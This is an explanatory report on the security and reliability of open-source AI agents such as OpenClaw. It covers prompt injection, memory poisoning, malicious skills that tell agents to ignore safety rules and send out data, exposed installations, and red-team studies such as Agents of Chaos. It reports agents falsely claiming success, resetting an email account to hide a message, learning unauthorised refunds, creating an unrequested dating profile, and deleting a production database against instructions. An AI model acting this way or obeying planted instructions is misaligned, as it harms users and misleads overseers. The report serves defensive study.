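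The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compared 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, which may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

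For intrusion, the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a few months to find and repair flaws using the best closed models before attackers can use similar abilities without supervision. The lag offers little protection against harassment or simple fraud, because open-weight models have been able to write convincing messages for years.

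## Attacks on agents that other people run

An attacker can take over someone else's agent instead of running his own, and that agent may already have a mailbox, a bank login and permission to run commands. He can hide instructions in something the agent reads, publish a malicious skill for operators to install, or connect to the agent over the internet if its operator has left it reachable.

### How prompt injection works

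Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives commands and data in the same form. Suppose you ask for your iPad receipt, and a stranger has sent you an email titled "iPad receipt" with a line telling the assistant to forward him your latest bank statement. The harness combines your request, its standing instructions and the emails it has found into one prompt. Developers train models to ignore such lines, but the training sometimes fails. The model then outputs a request to send the statement, which the harness can't distinguish from a request you wanted.

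*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* points out that the attacker never has to deal with the agent directly. He can send one email to thousands of people without knowing which of them run an agent. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that OpenClaw also accepts images, audio and video, so he could try putting the instruction in a photograph.

Stealing data this way requires three conditions, which Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. A specialist quoted by IT Security Guru (2026) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act externally. If any one is missing, the theft fails because there is nothing to steal, no way to deliver the instruction, or no way to get the data out. But the iPad errand needs all three, since the agent searches a private mailbox, reads what strangers have sent and messages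 your brother. Removing one would not prevent every harm either, since an agent that can't send anything could still follow a planted instruction to delete files.

Persistent memory can delay an attack's effect. A hostile email that the agent reads on Monday might lead it to save a note that a supplier has a new bank account. When you ask it to pay the supplier on Friday, the harness loads the note and the money goes to the attacker. By then Monday's email may be gone, and nothing in Friday's messages looks suspicious.

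Some malicious skills have used the same kind of persistence. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes one called project-init. After it runs once, every new agent session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. Two others rewrite the agent's prompt to give it a new identity and new goals.

### Hostile content and Moltbook

There is less evidence of prompt injection against real victims than the attention it gets would suggest. Intruder, which sells security scanning, says it has confirmed several cases in which attackers used prompt injection to get OpenClaw agents to reveal API keys and the content of emails. A researcher at Tenable, another security company, tried to get agents on a public forum to reveal information and run commands, with "minimal success", but thought a determined attacker would do better (Tenable, 2026).

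That forum was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Thousands of agents read strangers' posts there, so anyone who controlled the posts could have tried to inject instructions into all of them at once. For a short time, anyone on the internet could have done so. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found a database key in the site's public code within minutes. Such a key is normally harmless because the database checks what each visitor may see, but Moltbook's database had no such checks. Its founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

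The database held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Each token gave control of an agent's Moltbook account, but not of the agent itself or its owner's computer. However, some of the private messages contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, so far fewer than 1.5 million people were at risk.

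The ability to change posts mattered more for prompt injection than the leaked data did. Moltbook's first repairs stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but Wiz could still edit a live post, and did so as a test. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz did not report that anyone had used the access to attack agents, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw.

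### What a malicious skill does

A skill is a more dependable way to attack an agent than an email, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. In January 2026, Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. The skill contained instructions to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author without notifying the user, and a prompt injection directing the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. Cisco's scanning tool listed nine problems in the skill, two critical and five of high severity.

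Chang and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". Their test shows that a skill can turn the agent against its user, but they tested only one skill and don't name the language model, which might have affected the result. Cisco also had a product to promote, as the same post announced the free scanner, which the company later built into DefenseClaw, a free tool for managing OpenClaw that also draws on its AI security work.

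By contrast, *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a community document on GitHub, counts four claims in Cisco's post and rates none of them as exploitable in OpenClaw's code. Cisco and the analysis can both be right, because a malicious skill can work without a bug in the code if the agent follows the skill's instructions.

The largest known campaign, which the security company Koi (2026) named ClawHavoc, was cruder. The attackers published skills that looked like cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools or, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own program. Each had a professional-looking page whose "Prerequisites" section had instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, this meant pasting a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency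 wallet.

ClawHavoc used an old method of attack in a new setting. *MalSkillBench* similarly found that most of the 703 malicious skills it classified from ClawHub adapted familiar attacks on software add-ons. A few large campaigns accounted for most of the sample.

Later skills made more use of the agent itself. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found one called money-radar that offered financial advice. Before answering each question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, along with an instruction to always use the referral links. The publisher earned a commission and could change the recommendations at any time. Another skill, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to create false demand for a new token.

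Checking the money-radar skill before installation would not have shown what it would recommend later, because it fetched its list again each time. Hoppe (2026) reviews a June experiment that used the same weakness in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. A security company published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill had passed every check, the company changed what was at the address.

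Criminals have also published clones of existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The security company Zenity reports that one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. This figure is not a count of victims, because downloads may predate the malicious code and popularity figures can be faked. For example, someone had artificially pushed the skill "What Would Elon Do?" to first place in the registry.

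### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates run from 0.16% to 17%. The highest, recounted by Unit 42, comes from the security company Bitdefender, which examined skills from OpenClaw's first weeks. Koi's original audit covered every skill then on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent did much of the auditing, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked each finding. Koi launched its own skill-checking tool in the post that reported the audit, and Palo Alto Networks now sells a Koi product.

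Academic teams found far lower shares of malicious skills in larger collections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched two registries for skills with suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers baited with fake passwords. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, scanned seven registries with their own tool and reviewed all 620 skills it flagged.

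| Count | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 8% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills*, about March 2026 | 150,108 in seven registries, including ClawHub | 400 | 0.27% |

The shares differ mainly because the researchers looked in different places and at different times. ClawHub was new in early February, and a single campaign had published 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. By March the registry had more than 30,000 skills, and *MalSkills* confirmed 230 malicious ones there. If the scan covered the whole registry, the share had fallen below 1%. By then ClawHub had begun automated screening, and many of the early skills were gone.

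Liu and colleagues' figure is a minimum because their test ran each skill for at most 60 seconds. In a sample of 413 candidates that passed, 93% contained triggers that never fired in that time. But even if all 4,287 suspicious skills were malicious, the share would be 4.4%, well below Koi's first figure.

These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing something harmful, because a registry can contain hundreds of near-identical skills that hardly anyone downloads. One attacker made 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

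Cisco's post mentions a larger figure, that 26% of 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability, but Liu and colleagues note that this includes honest mistakes. Automated warnings also exaggerate the problem. In the *MalSkills* team's test, Cisco's scanner caught nearly all the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, almost all of its warnings would be false alarms in a registry where three skills in a thousand are malicious.

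### Installations reachable from the internet

OpenClaw's gateway has a control page for managing the agent. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect to it. Some operators open the page to the internet, for instance to reach an agent on a rented server. Anyone who gets past the login can then give the agent orders.

Companies that scan the internet can find these pages by their titles or icons. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the count grew in less than a week from about 1,000 to 21,639 on 31 January 2026. On 9 February, SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, published a count of 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes a sharp fall from a February peak, after which Censys could still confirm 63,070 on 31 March.

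*ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations in late March, about eight times the 63,070 that Censys counted at the end of that month. Censys's figure is safer to use because every installation it includes responded to a probe on the day of the count.

Most of the exposed installations that Censys saw in January still required a token, a kind of password, so an attacker would have had to steal the token or use a software flaw such as CVE-2026-25253. SecurityScorecard estimated that 35.4% of installations had such a flaw, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the company's figure as 63%.

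The scans also don't show how many agents attackers took over. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breaches. But many of the IP addresses belonged to cloud companies, which reassign them between customers, so some of the breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw.

SecurityScorecard also said that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network "out of the box". According to the community analysis, the public code shows that this is misleading. The standard installation accepts only local connections, but the configuration for Docker, a tool for running programs in containers, opens the page to the network. Since late January, OpenClaw has also required the operator to set a password before it will start with an open page. Older copies may be more permissive, and most of the installations SecurityScorecard found still used one of the project's old names.

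### Stolen agent files

An attacker can also steal an agent's files directly. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that sells data on such thefts, reported that malware on one person's computer had copied an OpenClaw folder. The folder held the token for the control page, the private key that identifies the user's device to OpenClaw, and the agent's memory and personality files. With the token, a thief could connect to the agent remotely if its control page was exposed.

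The malware was collecting files that might contain passwords, and the agent's folder happened to match. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write tools specifically for agent files, and a simple one already existed. One of the skills Koi found, a fake weather tool called rankaj, read the file where OpenClaw kept its credentials and sent the contents to an outside website.

Hudson Rock described one infection, so its report can't show how common such thefts are. The danger also extends beyond open agents, because malware that copies files can take the saved credentials of any program on the computer. If the program is an agent, the malware can also take its memory files, which contain a written record of the owner's life.

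### What openness adds

Prompt injection doesn't depend on an agent's licence. A closed agent that reads email, holds private data and can send messages meets the same three conditions. Moltbook's database would also have been just as exposed if every agent on the site had been a commercial product.

Malicious skills depend more on how a registry admits add-ons than on whether the agent's code is open. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish on ClawHub, and an OpenClaw agent can install skills by itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) notes. But the two registries that Liu and colleagues searched had no central vetting either, and they also serve Claude Code, which is closed. A company can avoid much of the danger by running add-ons on its own servers. OpenAI did this with its GPT Store, where an earlier study found 2,051 policy violations among 755,297 custom chatbots. That is about 0.27%, the same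 as the *MalSkills* share, but those chatbots could not run commands on a user's computer.

Exposed installations are more clearly a result of self-hosting. Someone who uses an agent on a company's website has no control page to leave open, whereas an OpenClaw operator may be setting up a server for the first time. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) names insecure settings and excessive privileges as the main ways for attackers to take control of the whole system. A hosted service can also fail and expose all its users at once, as Moltbook did. But Moltbook protected all of them within a night by repairing one database in four rounds, while tens of thousands of OpenClaw operators each had to fix their own installation.

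Public source code lets attackers look for flaws without probing a running system. It can also help them attack closed products, because companies often base their own agents on open ones. Defenders of open source reply that anyone else can search the same code and report what they find. OpenClaw's record supports them. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, the first 73 of OpenClaw's 470 security advisories up to mid-April came from a coordinated audit. Outsiders were also able to use the code to correct SecurityScorecard's claim about the default settings, which would have been much harder with a closed product.

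Outsiders can search OpenClaw's code more thoroughly than a closed agent's, so its high number of advisories doesn't mean that it has more flaws. The number also doesn't mean that the code is now safe. In February the community analysis found that none of the 59 claims it had collected from outside critics was exploitable in the then-current version, but hundreds of advisories followed over the next two months.

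Reading the code also does little to help attackers or defenders with prompt injection. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, and an attacker can write a hostile email without looking at the harness.

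## Failures without an attacker

An agent can delete the wrong file even if nobody has attacked it or tampered with its code. Language models make mistakes, and a long task gives an agent many chances to make one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p to the power n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, and to succeed 99% of the time it would need 99.99% per step.

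Many real errors share a cause, so they are not independent. If the model misreads "clear up my files" at the start, every later step may be wrong too. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the other one. It would still get 99% of its steps right, but would complete 99% of its tasks instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. When errors cluster, the agent fails less often but does more damage when it fails, because the harness feeds each result back to the model and later steps build on the mistake.

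Success also depends on whether the agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. But some mistakes can't be repaired. The agent can safely repeat a failed search of your mailbox, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover unless an approval step stops it first.

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who work on agents for users. Nineteen raised the problem of inaccurate models, which is worse in agents because errors compound over many turns. In a separate count, seven described failures that accumulate across an agent's components, such as its models and tools. One developer set a minimum performance of 80%, below which the agent would be "actively harming your system". If that 80% applied to each turn, ten turns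 in a row would succeed only about 11% of the time.

The interviews show what developers at one company worry about, not how often their agents fail. To guard against failures, fourteen developers had added checks on whether the agent completed its actions correctly, and one had made sure every action could be undone. Fifteen had made their agents less adaptable, for instance by giving them a fixed sequence of steps. That may suit a customer-service agent, but an assistant meant to do anything would lose much of its appeal.

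### Average success and consistency

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of completing each task. Users of the first agent can learn which two tasks to do by hand, but users of the second can't predict when it will fail.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures consistency by running each task several times. Average success is the share of all runs that succeed, and a stricter measure counts only the tasks that succeed on every run. An agent that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and an agent that has an 80% chance of success on each run of every task would both average 80%. Over five independent runs, the first would score 80% on the stricter measure and the second about 33%.

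In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is now the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.36.

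Consistency was low for all 15 models. Overall reliability, which also covers how well an agent copes with changed conditions and judges its own chances of success, improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely in the general tasks. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. The newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

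These results may not carry over to every open agent. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each set of tasks, and they note that another harness could produce a different pattern. They also did not test any open-weight models.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing an agent with repeated runs before relying on it, and doing more runs where mistakes would cost more. It also recommends setting a minimum result for each measure in advance instead of combining the measures into one score. A bank has the resources for such tests, but someone who installs a free assistant at home is unlikely to test each task repeatedly before relying on it.

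### Combinations nobody has tested

Even a careful publisher can test only some of the ways people will run its agent. Suppose the agent works with five models, has ten optional skills, and comes with a sandbox that can be on or off. Each skill is either installed or not, so there are 1,024 possible sets of skills. With five models and two sandbox settings, there are 10,240 configurations. Running one ten-minute task in each would take one computer 71 days, and five runs of each would take almost a year.

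Testers don't need to try every combination of settings, because many settings have no effect on one another and a few dozen runs can cover every pair. But skills are harder to isolate from one another than ordinary add-ons, because the model may receive instructions from several of them during one task. One skill might tell the agent to archive old mail, while another tells it to look for receipts only in the inbox. Each works alone, but together they could make the agent miss an archived receipt.

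Forking makes the problem worse because maintainers can change the code as well as the settings, which allows unlimited versions. The original project's test results may then be weak evidence of how the fork behaves. For example, KimiClaw did far worse than OpenClaw in one kind of attack test, although both used the same model.

It may also be unclear who should fix a fault that appears only in one combination of components. Fifteen of the developers in the study by Lee and colleagues described limited control over risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One team had to work around a flaw in a tool because the tool's developers did not prioritize fixing it. Those teams worked for the same company, whereas a fork maintainer, a skill author and a model provider may not even know of one another.

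### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, persistent memory and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine, where it could run any command and edit its own instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

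The paper reports at least ten significant security breaches and many other serious failures. Its eleven cases don't correspond one for one to these breaches. The ninth was mostly successful cooperation, and the eleventh took place after the two weeks. Researchers prompted most of what happened, so the last column of the table is a judgement about ordinary use.

| Case | What happened | Could it happen without an attacker? |
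|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent reset its own email program to get rid of one confidential message | Yes |
| 2 | Agents ran commands and handed over email records for people who were not their owners | Possibly |
| 3 | An agent refused to give out a social security number, then disclosed the whole email containing it | Possibly |
| 4 | Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days | Yes |
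| 5 | About ten emails with large attachments overloaded an agent's mail server | Yes |
| 6 | Kimi's provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects | Yes |
| 7 | A researcher used guilt to make an agent delete memories and agree to leave its chat server | No |
| 8 | A researcher copied the owner's display name and got an agent to delete its files | No |
| 9 | One agent taught another how to download research papers | Yes, and it was mostly useful |
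| 10 | A researcher controlled an agent through a rulebook that he could edit | No |
| 11 | A researcher posing as the owner got an agent to email a false accusation to its contacts | No |

In the first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a made-up password and later asked it to delete the email about the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and it eventually suggested resetting the whole account, which it did after she approved twice. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the reset had removed only the email set-up on its machine, which the owner had to reinstall. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

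In several cases, agents falsely reported success. These reports make recovery harder because the user has no reason to look for a mistake, and the report stays in the conversation that the model receives at later steps.

The fourth case involved several attempts to make agents run indefinitely. When a researcher asked one agent to watch a file for changes, it started two background programs with no stopping point and reported "Setup Complete!" In another attempt, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, over at least nine days. That would probably cost less than a dollar with a cheap model, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped a more expensive exchange. In a third attempt, one agent treated its own earlier messages as if a second copy of itself had written them, and posted its source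 code in the chat to compare the two. It stopped after about six minutes.

Two other failures occurred without a hostile request. Before the seventh case, the agent had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent, which the researcher in that case used to guilt-trip the agent. Scheduled tasks also often failed to start, a problem that an OpenClaw update on 10 February partly fixed.

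The agents also passed some difficult tests. One rejected more than 14 variations of disguised instructions, and others refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored messages directly. They did less on their own than the researchers expected, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, so they didn't measure how common those failures are. They also gave the agents unusually free access to their machines and used an early version of OpenClaw. Better engineering could fix some of the faults, such as the unreliable scheduling. Others may be harder to fix, including the agents' failure to keep track of who could read which channel.

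### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An installation can also drift from the version its publisher tested. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let OpenClaw agents read and post on Moltbook for 48 hours. They used four open-weight models and set each agent's initial level of caution to low, medium or high in its SOUL file, a text file that holds the agent's main rules of behaviour and that the agent can edit.

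The agents stored what they learned in six forms, including notes, changes to skills and changes to Python code, so an operator who checked only the memory files would miss some of it. Agents running MiniMax-M2.1 made the most changes to their SOUL files, while those running weaker models read the posts and changed little. Agents that started out highly cautious mostly left their instructions alone.

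To test whether the changes made agents less safe, the researchers gave all four models the SOUL file that a medium-caution MiniMax agent had rewritten. They tried 30 prompt injection attacks on each model before and after it received the file.

| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
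| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The attacks' success rate fell by 3 to 20 percentage points. Liu, Yu and colleagues think Moltbook's content explains this, because 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. A forum full of bad advice might have had the opposite effect. The result rests on one rewritten file, and a difference of one attack in 30 could easily be chance. The team tested only the agents' resistance to attacks, not whether they got better or worse at ordinary tasks.

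More worryingly, in a separate experiment in the same report, the researchers used a different agent program and gave 11 models a record of past actions that had earned good feedback, such as offering customers refunds that nobody had authorised. With this record in memory, ten of the models behaved unsafely more often. GPT-5.2 responded unsafely in none of ten customer-service cases without the record and in all ten with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the 40 cases, with or without the record. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the models, so the results don't measure how often this happens in normal use. But they show that an agent can learn unsafe behaviour from its own apparent successes, without any attacker.

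### A dating profile and a deleted database

In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people. The agent was also screening possible matches. Luo had set it up to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook, but had not explicitly asked for a dating profile. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

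Every step in this case may have worked, so a calculation based on failed steps doesn't describe it well. The agent joined a platform for agents, which fits the wording of Luo's instruction but probably not what he meant. A better model might have asked him first, but a simple rule in the harness requiring approval before the agent opens an account in someone's name would also have made it ask.

This kind of mistake can also harm other people. The news agency AFP found a MoltMatch profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. A person, rather than an agent, may have chosen the photographs, so the profile is not clear evidence of an agent's error.

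As an example of unintended deletion, Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a working service depends on, even though its instructions forbade this. Replit's product is closed, so the incident is not evidence about forks. It does show that an instruction in the prompt is weaker than a limit in the harness or on the database, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, but an agent cannot delete a database without permission to do so.

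### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The strongest evidence that failures without an attacker are becoming less of a problem comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

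A model could hardly complete such long tasks without recovering from many of its own mistakes. Most household errands would take a person minutes rather than 27 hours, so it would be wrong to assume that today's agents fail at them as often as agents did in 2025.

But a 50% horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. If each attempt were independent, it would complete five such tasks in a row only 3% of the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of a little over five.

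If an agent made independent fatal errors at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly nine hours in this case. The measured ratio is lower, so agents fail at shorter tasks more often than this assumption predicts from their 50% horizon. A rough extrapolation of METR's original curve to 99% success gives a horizon of only about eight minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust that figure. In data on 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes.

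The horizon is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that systematic errors in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With errors that large, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

METR's longest time horizons also come from software tasks with checkable answers, while a personal assistant often has to judge what its owner would want. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. A program can't check the answer to that task or to whether someone wants a dating profile, though the two require different kinds of judgement.

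Even a very reliable agent will sometimes fail when people use it all day. An assistant that runs 20 errands a day and completes 99% of them will fail about once every five days. Most of those failures may be trivial, such as a receipt it couldn't find. But a missing receipt and a wiped disk each count as one failure, so an operator can't use the success rate to estimate how much damage to expect.

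## How open-source agent projects limit harm

A publisher can limit harm through what it releases, which default settings it chooses and what it fixes afterwards, though it can't test every copy of its agent or make somebody else's language model reliable. Most of these measures have drawbacks for users, and people who fork the agent can undo many of them.

### Leaving abilities out before release

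Anyone who holds a model's weights can often train away its refusals, so a developer may try to keep the model from learning a dangerous ability in the first place. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

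The model therefore kept about five sixths of its improvement, and AISI still found it roughly level with a closed model released in June. One likely reason is that hackers and programmers need many of the same skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and noticing mistakes in it. A model without those skills would be of little use to programmers.

Removing knowledge may work better when ordinary users don't need it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and they resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text. But they could still use such text when it appeared in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find it and add it to the prompt.

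A model still lacks what it never learned after someone forks the harness, but the fork can use a different model. The harness's publisher can withhold even less. It could leave out a payment tool, but an operator could add one of the 1,578 payment servers that Stein counted.

Leaving functions out of a harness protects against accidents and attacks more than against misuse. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger describes moving functions out of the core program and into plugins, which are optional packages of code. A smaller core depends on fewer outside packages, so attackers have fewer packages they could tamper with to reach users. People who install the plugins to get the missing functions take on those risks again.

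### OpenClaw's trust model

Default settings determine how well an agent protects users who never change them. OpenClaw's documentation stated in May that "Sandboxing is off by default", and version 2.0 still runs commands directly on the host unless the operator changes the setting.

The project defends these defaults with a trust model. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust one another. Anyone who can message an agent can use whatever its tools can reach. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can also read and search the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway. People who don't trust one another need separate gateways, and preferably separate computers.

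The same document recommends that operators first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and rely on the model last, on the assumption that someone will manipulate it. That order makes sense because models have often followed planted instructions. But with the sandbox and the approval prompts both off, little limits what a manipulated agent can do on the host. Controlling who may message the agent also doesn't help when the hostile text is in an email that the agent opens by itself.

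Steinberger uses the trust model to criticise *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week test of six OpenClaw agents. He objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents administrator powers and left the sandbox off, then wrote as if this were the default setup. He has a point about the administrator powers, and about strangers sharing an agent built for one trusted person. His complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

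### Approval prompts and why people turn them off

Answering approval prompts takes time and attention. OpenClaw's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* describes prompts that arrive faster than anyone can read them, until users switch to "YOLO mode", in which the agent stops asking for approval. The company in the invented case removed its approval step for much the same reason.

Prompts also fail when the program misclassifies a command. A rule that forbids the deletion command "rm" doesn't work if the agent can place "rm" inside another command that the rule allows. OpenClaw now checks inside common wrapper commands of this kind and highlights what it finds. It still has to decide when to ask for approval, because a fixed list can't account for whether a deletion fits the task. OpenClaw's optional automatic mode applies the operator's rules first, automatically reviews low-risk commands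 outside those rules, and keeps a person involved for the rest. Fewer prompts should make people more likely to read each one, but the automatic reviewer may also make mistakes.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 tightened permissions in many places. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, sees the changes as a step towards software that an organisation could deploy for its employees. In its security notes, *v2026.8.1*, the project is unusually frank about the security gaps that remain after each change.

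| Change in version 2.0 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An approval applies only to the exact command, session and person, and OpenClaw checks that a reviewed script hasn't changed | Other software that the script relies on can still change what it does |
| Operators can limit each session to reading, to guarded actions or to one workspace | Existing sessions keep their old settings |
| OpenClaw can send a protected password to an approved website without showing it to the model | This works only for some web requests, and OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the stored passwords |
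| OpenClaw marks text from websites and tools as untrusted | Hostile text can still influence the model |
| Users see what an external plugin can do before installing it, and again if an update asks for more | Plugins that come with OpenClaw skip the review, and those already enabled keep their access |
| OpenClaw prepares code from outside contributors in a sandbox | Ordinary commands still run directly on the host by default |

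File permissions can protect the unencrypted passwords from other users of the computer, but usually not from malware that runs under the owner's account, like the program that copied an OpenClaw folder in February. Encryption would help only if the malware couldn't also get the key, which is hard to ensure when an agent has to work unattended. Operators can instead keep passwords in a separate service such as 1Password, but they have to set it up.

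OpenClaw 2.0's new installer also postpones complicated settings so that people can talk to their agent sooner, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register. This makes the defaults more important, since more people will have a working agent before they have seen the security settings.

A fork made after version 2.0 starts with all these protections, but its maintainer can remove any of them. An older fork lacks them until its maintainer merges them in.

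### Containers in NanoClaw, a sandbox in Codex

Worries about isolation helped create demand for alternatives such as NanoClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026). NanoClaw is a small open-source assistant developer Gavriel Cohen published in early 2026. It runs each agent in a container, a sandbox with its own file system. The agent can access only the folders the operator shares with it, and its commands run inside the container instead of on the host.

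In the invented case, a container would have kept the agent away from the family photographs if the customer hadn't shared that folder. But she asked the agent to clear up her files, so she would probably have shared it. A container also wouldn't stop a mistaken payment or a false post, because the agent makes these through accounts it has permission to use.

According to NanoClaw's documentation, contributors should write skills that change a user's own fork, for instance by adding support for Telegram, instead of adding features to the main program. This keeps the main program small enough for one person to read, so it is easier to check. But each user ends up with a slightly different program that nobody else has tested, and an upstream fix may not fit every fork.

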